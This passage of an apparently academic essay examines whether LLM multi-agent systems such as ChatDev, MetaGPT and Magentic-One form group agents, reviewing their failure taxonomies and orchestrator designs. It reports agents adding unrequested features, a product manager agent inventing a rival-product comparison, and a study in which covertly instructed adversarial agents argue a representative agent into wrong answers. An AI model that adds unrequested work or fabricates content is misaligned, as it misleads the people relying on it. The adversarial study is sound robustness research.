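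MetaGPT also solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone. But when they ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on the prompt and on how they extracted the code from its answers. They also attribute 4.2 points of MetaGPT's score to having the engineer run its own tests. Without those points, MetaGPT would have scored 81.7%, about the same as a single call to GPT-4 with the best prompt and extraction method. The exercises are very small, though, and a company might be more useful on larger projects.

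Both teams also tested their systems with roles removed. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from every agent's instructions, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, the largest effect of any component they removed. A programmer agent whose role mentioned a preference for graphical interfaces wrote programs with windows and buttons, while one without a role wrote programs for the command line. On two tasks, MetaGPT's engineer scored 1 out of 4 working alone, while a team of four roles scored 4. But removing a role from MetaGPT also removes its document and a step of the work, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the role itself and how much from the extra step.

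As of 2026, researchers mainly use these systems as reference designs and to study how multi-agent systems fail. The 2026 survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* still presents MetaGPT as an example of agents that coordinate through structured messages.

### French and Hess on the structure of a company

The philosopher Peter French proposed that a company's decisions are its own because of its corporate internal decision structure, which consists of an organisational chart and recognition rules. The chart sets out the company's positions and who answers to whom. The rules determine which decisions count as the company's, for example by requiring that the board approve a merger in a recorded vote and that the merger fit established policy. A director may vote for a merger because he hopes for a better job afterwards, but the company still merges for its own reason, such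 as entering a new market, if that is the reason its policies and procedures recognise.

French concluded that companies are moral agents, and *A Kantian approach to moral corporate agency* (Schackermann, 2008) defends this view against several objections. Only French's account of how individual contributions become a corporate decision is needed for the question about software. Critics have objected that the official structure often doesn't match how companies really decide. For instance, a chief executive may settle a matter over lunch and have the board approve it later.

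This objection applies less to Kendy Hess's account because it includes informal practice. On her view, a company's structure embodies a rational point of view, which is a set of commitments about what is true and worth pursuing that is coherent enough to act on. These commitments lie in routines and habits as well as in written policies, and employees act on them at work even when their own opinions differ. A bank may be cautious because of how it reviews loans and promotes staff, although nobody decided that it should be and many of its employees enjoy taking risks. Pankratz (2026) argues in *Grounded Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities* that such a company exists because people participate in an enduring organisation in a structured way, but that some of its capacities belong only to the organised whole.

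### Whether the roles work as offices

An office in a company comes with powers as well as a title. An auditor who can't withhold approval, for example, is an auditor in name only. These are the powers that the original designs give to their roles:

| | Can a role overrule another? | Can it reopen a decision? | Can it bind later work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | One agent instructs the other, which may refuse with a reason | Only within the same conversation | Both agents keep the task in context |
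| ChatDev | One agent instructs, but the pair is supposed to agree | Reviewers and testers can get the code changed, but no step returns to the design | Later phases start from earlier solutions |
| MetaGPT | The quality assurance engineer can correct code, but no role can reject the requirements or the design | Failed tests reopen the code, but nothing reopens the requirements or the design | Later roles work from the documents |

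ChatDev and MetaGPT nominally have both elements that French describes. The list of roles and the order of work form a minimal organisational chart. ChatDev also has a rule for recognising decisions, under which a reply that begins with the marker counts as the result of the discussion. But this rule concerns only the form of the reply. A human company's rules also concern authority, so the company will normally disown a contract that a junior clerk signs without authority, even on company letterhead.

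Cemri, Pan and colleagues found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) that this difference matters in practice. ChatDev's chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints. The real process departed from the chart, so the objection to French applies to software too, although in software the departure is easy to find in the logs and easy to correct. Cemri and colleagues changed the instructions so that only the more senior role could close a discussion. They also let the work loop back, up to a fixed limit, until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review. Both changes gave senior roles powers that their titles had implied but that they had previously lacked, and both improved ChatDev's results, though many failures remained.

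MetaGPT fits Hess's account better than French's. Its documents contain claims about rival products, goals for the new one and commitments about how to build it, and later agents act on these even if they would have chosen differently on their own. Its operating procedures also give every project the same priorities, such as careful analysis before coding. But the kind of point of view Hess describes normally develops over a company's life. In MetaGPT's main version each project runs independently, so if users found the last three programs confusing, that would not affect the next one.

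In an extension that Hong and colleagues tried, every agent reads feedback from earlier projects before starting a new one and revises the constraints in its own instructions. The system can then acquire habits that no programmer wrote. But each role learns separately, so the architect might learn to use as few outside libraries as possible while the engineer learns to rely on them, and nothing would detect the conflict until it caused an error. The extension also can't change how the roles communicate, which a human company can do by reorganising.

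### The requirements document as a goal

The requirements document is the best candidate for a system-level goal in any of the three systems. If someone changes the colour program's goal from real-time updates to updates on a mouse click before the architect starts, the edit will tend to redirect all four agents and change the design, the tasks and the code. After the engineer has started, the same edit may have no effect, because the engineer goes back to the requirements only when a test fails.

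A conflict between roles shows the limits of this goal. Suppose the architect finds that reading the screen continuously will severely slow the user's computer. In a human company, the architect would take this to the product manager, and they might agree on an update every half second. MetaGPT's architect can record the problem under the heading for anything unclear, but the procedure has no step in which the product manager answers. The project manager then divides up a design that ignores either the requirement or the problem. The requirements document stays the same because nobody can revise it, even though the product may no longer conform to it.

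ChatDev's agents also often add features that nobody requested, such as a graphical interface or increasing difficulty in a game. Qian and colleagues, who noticed this, regard it as a possible benefit, and many clients would probably be pleased. But a contractor would normally check with the client before adding features, and ChatDev has no step for that.

Both systems are flexible at the coding stage. When a module is missing, the programmer or engineer changes the code and tries again. This flexibility doesn't extend to the project as a whole. If MetaGPT's product manager loses access to the web and invents its comparison of rival products, the architect still starts as soon as the document appears in the pool.

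### How multi-agent systems fail

Cemri and colleagues collected traces, complete logs of what the agents wrote and did, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Their annotators read the traces without a fixed list of errors, developed categories as they read, and refined the definitions where they disagreed. The team derived MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure, from 150 traces. They have since released more than 1,600 annotated traces, according to the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

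Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The human experts reached 0.88. Cemri and colleagues also used a language model to label more traces than people could read. It matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

| Class | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
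| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These figures are shares of the failures that annotators recorded, not of all runs. They also changed between versions of the work, so small differences between the classes mean little. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes earlier figures of about 42%, 37% and 21%.

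In almost two thirds of the failures in the middle row, an agent acts against its own reasoning or drifts from the task, which an agent working alone can also do. The row therefore overstates how often agents fail to combine what they know. The clearest failures of belief integration are withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, losing the history of a conversation and restarting it, which together make up only about 8% of all failures. Adding failures to ask for clarification brings the total to about 15%.

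Some verification failures are also failures of integration. If a reviewer has both the requirements and the code but approves the code without comparing them, any conflict between them remains because the system didn't check for it. For example, a chess program can compile and start but still accept illegal moves. A reviewer who compares the two carefully but misunderstands the rules of chess has made an ordinary error. If every missing or incorrect check counted as a failure of integration, the total would rise to about 32%.

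Even the low figure for withheld information is hard to interpret. Annotators can label information as withheld only if they notice that it's missing. Software tasks usually start from one request that several agents can see, so there is less to withhold than on HiddenBench, where agents hold private facts. As *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out, several kinds of misalignment can occur only where agents communicate, so a system whose agents rarely communicate will look better on this measure.

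Later studies show how much the reported failures depend on the categories and sample used. *MAADBench* (2026) adds two classes to MAST, one for a single agent's mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or falling for a distractor, and one for errors that a later step inherits from an earlier one. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws partly on problems from the code-sharing site GitHub and sorts failures into 65 types. About 63% of its GitHub cases fall into types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

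Many failures have mundane causes. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework that begins by recruiting a team of agents. With a small Qwen model, more than half of the errors on two of three question sets came from output in the wrong format. A group will fail if its software can't read its agents' output, but this isn't evidence that the group lacks a common view.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases closer to the question of belief integration. In one forecasting task, later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance. In another, criticism from peers led agents to abandon a correct minority view, so the group lost information that one of its members already had.

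Researchers also find it harder to identify the main cause of a failure than to recognise the kinds of failure present. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds chose a primary category for each failure from four derived from MAST. Their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two annotators. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes often interact. So the 15% figure is a rough guide to how often annotators see agents fail to share or keep information, and it doesn't measure how many projects would have succeeded if the agents had done so.

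### Whether the job titles are decoration

A defender of these systems can point out that they have much of what makes a human company an agent, including a division of labour, standing procedures and written commitments that constrain later work. The finished program may follow a plan that no single agent would have produced. The organisation even survives a complete change of staff. When Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT on three different models, the roles, documents and procedures stayed the same, although the quality of the software varied greatly.

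A sceptic will reply that such a system is a prompt pipeline with job titles. The order of work is fixed, and the "chief executive" owns nothing, hires no one and is accountable for nothing. If a developer renamed the roles "call 1" to "call 5" and kept the rest of their instructions, the same documents would pass between them in the same order.

ChatDev's drop from 88% to 58% without role descriptions shows only that the descriptions influence the model. Telling a programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, for example, would be just as useful in a pipeline whose steps had no titles. A better experiment would change titles and powers separately. If swapping the titles "chief executive" and "tester" made no difference while the powers stayed the same, the titles would be only labels. If changing which agent could close a discussion or send work back changed the results, the organisation would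 be affecting them. Cemri and colleagues made changes to ChatDev that come close to this second test, and the changes improved its performance.

The sceptic is right about the titles, but the objection doesn't cover the whole design. A tester that can send code back and an engineer that can run it hold different offices, whatever they are called, though their power is over the code and hardly extends to the plan. Whether copies of one model can be separate members at all is a further question.

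### How the software companies meet the three conditions

ChatDev and MetaGPT partly meet the goal condition. A single request or requirements document guides several agents, and the system keeps revising its code until the code runs. But the sequence of steps is fixed, and the agents do some work without regard to the goal. For example, MetaGPT's quality assurance engineer tests whether a component returns the colour it was given. CAMEL also meets the condition in part. It is more flexible than the other two because its instructing agent can change the next step when something goes wrong, but only that agent has this flexibility.

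These systems also partly meet the belief condition, and MetaGPT comes closest. Its pool collects the work of several roles, and when a test fails, the engineer compares the code with earlier documents before the system delivers anything. MetaGPT would therefore pass a test with a planted error that crashes the program, provided the engineer could fix it within three attempts. It would probably fail if the planted conflict were between the requirements and the design, because the code could follow the design and run without errors. ChatDev has a similar loop for code but discards the reasons behind its decisions. CAMEL has only the shared conversation, and nothing checks it for conflicts.

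The systems also partly meet the decision condition. Each has a process that turns the agents' contributions into software, but one role alone writes each of MetaGPT's main documents, and one of ChatDev's agents could end a discussion without the other. Nothing stops later agents from departing from an earlier decision. Cemri and colleagues' modified version of ChatDev could fully meet the condition, because it would release software only after the software had passed the reviews and the responsible officer had approved it. Even in that version, no agent can do an orchestrator's main task, which is to rewrite the project's plan while the work is under way.

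## Orchestrator–worker hierarchies

An orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents (workers) and combines their results. Because it chooses the steps during the run, it can change the plan when something goes wrong, which MetaGPT's fixed sequence doesn't allow. But when one agent holds the plan, the system may have a goal and coherent views only because that agent has them, a doubt that didn't arise with debate.

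### Magentic-One and its two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of five built at Microsoft Research. An orchestrator directs the other four. The WebSurfer operates a browser, the FileSurfer reads documents, the Coder writes programs, and the ComputerTerminal, which contains no language model, runs them.

One of their test questions asks which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The orchestrator begins by writing a task ledger with four lists. For this question, they might include:

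- facts that the question gives or that the team has verified, such as that only cities in the United States count;
- facts to look up, such as each president's birthplace;
- facts to work out, such as which city lies farthest west;
- educated guesses, such as that one of the cities is Honolulu.

Keeping the guesses separate lets the team use information from the model's training without treating it as established fact. The orchestrator then reads a description of each worker and adds a plan that assigns the steps to the workers.

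Before every step, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger, recording whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should receive. Whenever the team is repeating itself or not making progress, a counter goes up by one. Once the counter passes two, the orchestrator stops, considers what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, and rewrites the facts, guesses and plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start on the new plan. This continues until the orchestrator judges the task complete or the program reaches a limit on time or attempts. The orchestrator then gives its answer, or its best guess.

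With 2024 models, the team solved 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants on which people score 92%. When Fourney and colleagues substituted a simpler orchestrator that only picked the next agent, performance fell by 31%. This change removed planning, loop detection and explicit instructions as well as the ledgers, so we can't attribute the drop to the loss of the ledgers alone.

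Removing any one worker reduced performance by between 21% and 39%, but some of the reduced teams compensated for the loss. Without the Coder and the ComputerTerminal, the FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output. Without the FileSurfer, the team looked for an online viewer that would open a PDF. Nobody had programmed these workarounds, and they are good evidence of purposive flexibility, since the team kept pursuing the same end after it lost its usual means.

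### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers research questions from the web and from a user's documents. A lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the program cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then creates several workers, typically three to five, which search at the same time in separate contexts and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to create more workers or change its strategy. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

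Early versions delegated badly and created 50 workers for simple questions. When a lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage without dividing the topic, one worker studied the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent now has to give each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

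On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which a single agent searched too slowly to finish. But multi-agent systems also use far more tokens, typically about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. When Anthropic analysed BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from searching more. The organisation helps mainly by letting the system search through more material than a single context could hold.

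In this 2025 version, the lead agent waits for a whole set of workers to finish and can't correct one midway. The workers also can't contact each other. If one finds that its company has merged with another on the list, the worker researching the other company will continue without that information.

### Subagents and agent teams in 2026

By March 2026, at least seven coding tools supported subagents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral (Willison 2026). According to *Subagents*, OpenAI's guide to subagents in its coding tool Codex, the main reason to use them is that test logs, error messages and exploratory notes pile up in a long conversation and make the model less reliable. Subagents handle this noisy work elsewhere, while the requirements, constraints and decisions stay in the main conversation. According to Vaughan's *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation*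 (2026), Codex waits for every subagent's result, combines the results into one response and closes the subagents' threads. Vaughan's *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (2026) describes a newer option for developers that lets the main model create a tree of subagents and exchange messages with them.

Anthropic's Claude Code has subagents too, and a looser arrangement called agent teams. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams as experimental, and they are off by default. Anthropic explains that a lead agent fills a shared task list, creates teammates and combines their findings. Osmani reports in *Claude Code Swarms* that teammates can write directly to one another and pick up new tasks without waiting for the lead. Morph, a software vendor, adds in its guide *Claude Code Agent Teams* that teammates load the same project instructions as the lead but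 not its earlier conversation, and that the session that creates a team leads it for as long as the team exists.

Other developers have increased the number of workers. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, claims up to 100 workers for its Kimi K2.5 system and 300 for its successor. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, and that creating a worker was one of the actions it could choose. Developers call such systems swarms, but they are closer to a firm with one manager than to a hive of bees. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as having one orchestrator that plans, creates the workers, coordinates them and writes the final synthesis.

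*ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system that gives its orchestrator less power. The orchestrator can create tasks and post to a shared board, but the program gives it the tool for sending a report to the user only after the run has passed a series of checks. A worker that finishes a task keeps its history and becomes a reviewer when it is next idle, without the orchestrator assigning it that role.

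These systems differ in what the agents have in common and in what is left when a worker finishes:

| | What the agents share | What outlasts a worker's task |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | The task ledger | The ledger, until the whole task ends |
| Anthropic's research system | Little directly, because findings go through the lead agent | The saved plan and any files that workers stored |
| Codex subagents | The findings they return to the main conversation | The main conversation |
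| Claude Code agent teams | A task list, messages and project instructions | Team and task files on the user's disk |
| *ArcticSwarm* | A board and a list of tasks | The board, and the workers with their histories |

Persistence has limits even in the agent teams. Anthropic lists the resumption of an interrupted session among their known weaknesses, although the files remain.

### Hierarchies compared with other arrangements

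Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether an orchestrator improves results when every system has the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The updated version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement across six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and the program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, workers communicate only with an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, agents debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but workers can also exchange some messages directly.

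The middle three columns give the change in performance relative to a single agent:

| | Average success | Financial analysis | Planning in a game | Software repair | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | +57% | −70.0% | −14.9% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | +80.8% | −50.3% | −3.1% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | +74.5% | −41.5% | −5.4% | 7.8 |
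| Hybrid | 45.2% | +73.1% | −39.1% | −2.1% | 5.1 |

The type of task mattered far more than the type of team. Financial analysis divides naturally, so one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. The planning tasks, which come from Minecraft, don't divide. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took a single step, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

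On web browsing, the centralised teams did only 0.2% better than a single agent, while Anthropic reports a 90.2% improvement. The two tests differ in many ways, but part of the gap is probably due to the study's equal token budgets for teams and single agents, since Anthropic's team could use far more tokens than its single agent. The study's budgets averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, so the results are weak evidence about systems that work for hours.

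The error factor in the last column estimates from the agents' logs how much extra work results from failures of coordination, not how many more wrong answers a team gives. Independent teams have an error factor of about 17, but they failed on 63% of tasks, against 53% for a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the error factor didn't significantly predict performance once they accounted for efficiency and other measures of coordination.

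Their breakdown of errors bears more directly on belief integration. Single agents contradicted themselves or their own premises at rates between 12.3% and 18.7%. The rate was 16.8% in independent teams, 11.5% in decentralised teams and 9.1% in centralised ones. Agents also lost track of established facts less often in centralised teams (8.3%) than in independent ones (24.1%). An orchestrator can catch a contradiction between two agents because it reads both reports before combining them, while an independent team is close to a pure aggregate and has no way to do this. But decentralised teams, whose agents debate with one another, achieve much of the same improvement without a leader. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, 12.4% against 1.8% in centralised teams, probably because their communication rules were more complicated.

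### A leader that gives way to its peers

An orchestrator's check is less useful if the reports it receives can lead it to abandon a correct view. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues tested this with a representative agent that reads the opinions of five peers and then gives the final answer. Ordinary peers try to answer the question, while adversaries have covert instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The questions concern social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools, and each has one correct answer.

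Ko and colleagues varied four things:

- Number. Most of the models withstood one or two adversaries, but accuracy collapsed once three of the five peers argued for a wrong answer. With five adversaries, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.
- Ability. Adversaries that ran on a more capable model did more damage. A representative on Qwen2.5 14B resisted adversaries on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B better than it resisted copies of its own model.
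- Length. A single adversary did more harm with three paragraphs than with one sentence. On questions about social bias where the text settled the answer, the longer argument cost Qwen2.5 14B about 10 percentage points.
- Style. Appeals to expertise or logic swayed Qwen2.5 14B on academic questions. They had no added effect on Qwen2.5 7B, which the number of adversaries had already swayed.

Deferring to a majority is sometimes reasonable. The representative didn't know that some peers were trying to mislead it, and agreement among several peers is usually better evidence than one's own first thought. The effect of argument length is harder to justify, because making an argument for a false answer longer doesn't make it better evidence. The models were small or old, though Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reasoning model. Each trial had only one round, so the representative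 couldn't ask for proof or have another agent check, as an orchestrator can.

Kim and colleagues' finding that central checking reduces errors is compatible with the new results. Workers that make unrelated mistakes will tend to disagree, which gives the orchestrator a reason to recheck their work, but if several workers make the same mistake, their agreement will look like confirmation.

In the experiments, the representative often changed its verdict when a majority formed against it, so a system with one official decision-maker can behave much like a vote. It may then have the same weakness as voting, because an orchestrator that adopts its reviewers' majority view on each question will reproduce the contradiction in the release table.

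### Whether the workers are only tools

If the orchestrator makes the plan, settles every conflict and writes the answer, we can describe everything the system does without mentioning a group. The orchestrator wants to answer the question, believes the workers' reports that it finds convincing, and uses the workers as a person uses a search engine. The system has a goal and beliefs only in the sense that the orchestrator has them.

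Magentic-One can be described this way. Its ComputerTerminal is plainly a tool, and the orchestrator sends instructions to the other agents in the same way. Fourney and colleagues compare the orchestrator's exchanges with the WebSurfer to a telephone support call, in which one person knows what to do but has to relay instructions because they can't touch the machine. Codex fits the description even better, since the decisions stay in one conversation and the subagents' threads close once they have reported.

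Kim and colleagues found that in centralised teams on the browsing task, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. The workers' large effect on the result doesn't answer the objection, because the quality of a tool also affects the result. An amateur with a large telescope will see more than an astronomer with binoculars, but that doesn't make the telescope a member of a group.

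Philosophers have had the same dispute about human groups. Thomas Hobbes held that people can form a company or a state by authorising one person to speak and act for all of them. List and Pettit later called this view a "redundant realism". On this view, group agents exist, but any claim about them can be restated as a claim about individuals, namely the spokesperson and the others who have agreed to follow.

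Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, questions whether Pettit's own alternative avoids its difficulties. On Pettit's account, members whose majority judgments conflict come under pressure to reason as a group, and doing so makes them a group agent. Townsend imagines three television viewers, a majority of whom want a diving event to replace one of two series, though each series also has a different majority in favour of keeping it. These majorities conflict, but the viewers haven't been irrational, because they aren't one entity. A court's judges, by contrast, share a purpose that contradictory rulings would defeat, so Townsend grants that each judge has a reason to want consistent rulings. But he objects that if the court itself must decide to start reasoning as one, it seems that it must already be an agent.

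This criticism shows at most that Pettit's alternative has a problem too, so it doesn't vindicate the spokesperson model. The problem is also less serious for software. Before any of the agents runs, a developer can write the step that checks for conflicts, so the group doesn't have to act to bring itself into existence.

Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status as an agent also depends on whether others recognise it as one. Software would meet this condition too easily. For example, a user of Anthropic's research system converses with what appears to be one respondent, whether one agent or a dozen did the work.

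### Ready-made and constructed voices

By 2023, Pettit treated the spokesperson as a useful introduction to group agency, not merely as a mistake. When the members have agreed to follow a spokesperson, her statement that the group intends something makes it the group's intention, rather than reporting what the group already thinks. She may direct every action or intervene only when standard routines run into a problem. Pettit still warns that the result may be just an individual who has gained power because others carry out her wishes.

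He contrasts this with a voice that the group constructs. A dictator's will exists before the group adopts it, so the group takes its voice "off the rack". Pettit says the same of a majority vote, because the members' separate opinions fix its result on each question. A constructed voice, such as the outcome of his straw vote, must fit the group's earlier judgments, so the members may have to work out a position that neither a leader nor a vote supplied.

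A hierarchy's voice is therefore just the orchestrator's if the orchestrator can ignore every report and every earlier decision. The voice is at least partly constructed when the orchestrator can be required to change its answer in light of the workers' findings and the system's record. This is possible even in a system with a leader. A company's chief executive, for example, speaks for the company, but she has to work within its budget and contracts, and the board can overrule or dismiss her.

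### Ledgers, vetoes and replaceable leaders

The task ledger in Magentic-One is the most obvious candidate for something that belongs to the system and not to its leader. The agents clear their contexts after each change of plan, so the next stage depends heavily on the ledger's contents. Editing the goal and plan in the ledger at that moment should redirect the entire team, including the orchestrator. In Anthropic's research system, the saved plan is more like a backup, because the lead agent normally has the plan in its own context and needs the copy only after the program has cut off the earlier text.

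A forgetful man who relies on a diary is still one agent, and his diary is part of how he remembers. If the orchestrator alone writes the ledger and can change it at will, the ledger could be part of the orchestrator's memory in the same way. Fourney and colleagues also describe the plan in Magentic-One as a hint, which neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow exactly. For the ledger to hold the group's commitments, other agents would need some control over its contents, and the orchestrator would need a reason to respect an entry it no longer agrees with.

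Replacing the orchestrator is a stronger test. Pettit requires that a group agent's way of updating its attitudes survive changes in its personnel. To test this, a developer could stop a run halfway, remove the orchestrator and give the stored record to a different model. If the new orchestrator pursues the same goal and builds on the earlier findings, the plan doesn't depend on the first orchestrator, but if it has to start again, the plan did depend on the first one.

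Fourney and colleagues came close to this in one version of Magentic-One. They used a reasoning model, o1-preview, to write the orchestrator's ledger and plan, and kept GPT-4o to manage the individual steps. Two different models therefore filled the role of orchestrator, connected by the ledger. Anthropic also describes agents that, as they near their context limit, hand over to fresh agents that continue from stored notes. The agent teams in Claude Code are less flexible, if Morph is right that the lead can't change.

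A replaceable leader can still have absolute power, because a leader is limited by the power of others to refuse. For example, a kingdom outlives its king, but if each new king may cancel every law and treaty, the kingdom's policy at any time is just the current king's policy.

*ArcticSwarm* goes furthest in this direction. Its orchestrator can't deliver a report until the program unlocks the tool for doing so, however it rates the draft, and the reviewers can begin without its permission. A persistent reviewer can probably delay a report but not block it for good, because the program waits only 300 seconds by default for unfinished work and allows a limited number of repairs. Human institutions often have the same arrangement. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills but can't stop them, and it still has a part in how Parliament decides.

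### The release team gets an orchestrator

Suppose the developer puts an orchestrator in charge of the release and tells it to ship only secure updates that pass their tests. The orchestrator sends agent A to read the test log and agent B to read the security scan. A reports that every test passes. B reports that the update is secure, but adds that the login test failed when the scanner ran it again. The fixed pipeline had no way to act on this conflict, but the orchestrator can send agent C to repeat the test. If the test fails again, the orchestrator can correct the record and hold the update.

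It can also work around a missing tool. If the developer removes the program that runs the tests, the orchestrator can have A inspect the login code instead, much as Magentic-One's FileSurfer worked out what a program would print.

However, the correction depends on what reaches the orchestrator. B was asked about security, so it might leave the login test out of its summary. Workers must report to the orchestrator, which gives them less opportunity to withhold facts than the agents in HiddenBench had, but summarizing a long document always loses some information. To reduce this loss, Anthropic recommends that workers save their full output as files and send the lead agent only a reference. These files can conflict with the orchestrator's record, though. If A's original report stays in the folder after the orchestrator has corrected its record, an agent that later writes the customer notice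 may read the file and announce that the update passed every test.

Suppose A, B and C are reviewers with the judgments in the release table. The orchestrator can easily produce a consistent verdict by accepting A's view and releasing the update, or by accepting B's and holding the update as insecure. But if the orchestrator may choose any reviewer, the three reviews are only advice.

The developer could change this with two rules. First, the orchestrator must derive its decision from the findings in a shared ledger. Second, a reviewer can dispute any finding, which stops the release until a new test or a vote settles the dispute. If B disputes the security finding, the orchestrator can't simply accept A's review and ship the update. It still proposes the plan and writes the report, but the decision now depends on a process it doesn't control.

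### How hierarchies meet the three conditions

Magentic-One meets the goal condition in full, which no earlier design did. Its ledger guides all the agents, and the team finds new steps when its usual ones fail. Codex subagents meet the condition only in part, because the goal stays in the main conversation and each subagent may receive only its own assignment. Anthropic's research system falls between the two. It is as flexible as Magentic-One, but the lead agent holds the goal for most of the run.

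Hierarchies only partly meet the belief condition, but they come closer than debates or software companies do. Information from separate workers goes into one shared record, and the orchestrator can reopen a question before the system acts. But none of Magentic-One's five questions is about whether the facts in the ledger are consistent with one another. The team revises these facts when it gets stuck, so a false entry that causes no trouble can remain until the end. A reviewer that compared every new finding with the ledger would fix this if its corrections also reached the files that other agents use.

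The single-leader objection is strongest on the decision condition. In an ordinary hierarchy, the orchestrator can settle the result whatever the workers report, so the system only partly meets the condition. The checks in *ArcticSwarm* move some of that power to the procedure. The release team with disputable findings would fully meet the condition, because no agent could settle the result alone and the orchestrator would have to hold back an update it would otherwise ship.

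## Whether assigned goals and identical members rule out group agency

In nearly every system described so far, a person supplies the goal, and often all the agents run on the same model. The main exception is the message board of July 2026, where agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. A critic can argue that a system whose goal comes from someone else, or whose members are copies of each other, is not a group agent, however well its developer has organised it. Some computer scientists go further and doubt that most of these systems contain several agents in the proper sense.

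### Goals that come from someone else

A user's request gives the system its goal, which disappears when the run ends. On this view, the release team is a tool, like a hammer, and does not itself want a secure update.

The most demanding version of this objection comes from theories of agency based on living things. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply such theories to language models and conclude that they aren't autonomous agents. Among their reasons are that a model doesn't generate its own norms or goals, isn't the product of its own activity, and isn't directly affected by that activity. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, explains that on this approach an agent's norms must come from the conditions of its own existence. A bacterium that fails to find sugar dies, so finding sugar matters to the bacterium itself.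 If the release team ships a broken update, the customers suffer and the developer may lose her job, but nothing happens to the team.

Suppose some investors set up a company to build one bridge. Its charter allows no other business and requires it to dissolve when the bridge opens. The company borrows money, hires a contractor, and moves the foundations when surveyors find soft ground. The investors chose the goal, and it will lapse when the company dissolves. But the company still made the decision to move the foundations, because it held the goal at the time and used it to settle a question the investors had never considered.

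Whether a system now holds and pursues a goal therefore doesn't depend on where the goal came from. The tests of editing the goal and blocking the usual route apply regardless of who chose it. Magentic-One does well on both tests, although its goal is a user's request. A fixed pipeline would keep to its route even if it had written its own prompts.

A defender of the biological standard can reply that the bridge company, like many companies, has something at stake because it can go bankrupt. But a state railway whose losses the treasury always covers can't go bankrupt, and it still draws up timetables and tries to run trains on time. So having something at stake doesn't seem necessary for agency in List's sense, though it may be for the autonomous agency that Barandiaran and Almendros have in mind.

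A more troubling problem is that most of these systems would work just as hard for the opposite goal if the user had assigned it. A law firm is a little like this, because it may argue for a tenant on Monday and a landlord on Tuesday. But the firm also has standing commitments of its own, such as which clients it will turn away. When a multi-agent system turns down a request, the refusal usually comes from the training of the individual models. The system can hold an assigned goal during a run, but it rarely has lasting commitments of its own for judging the next goal.

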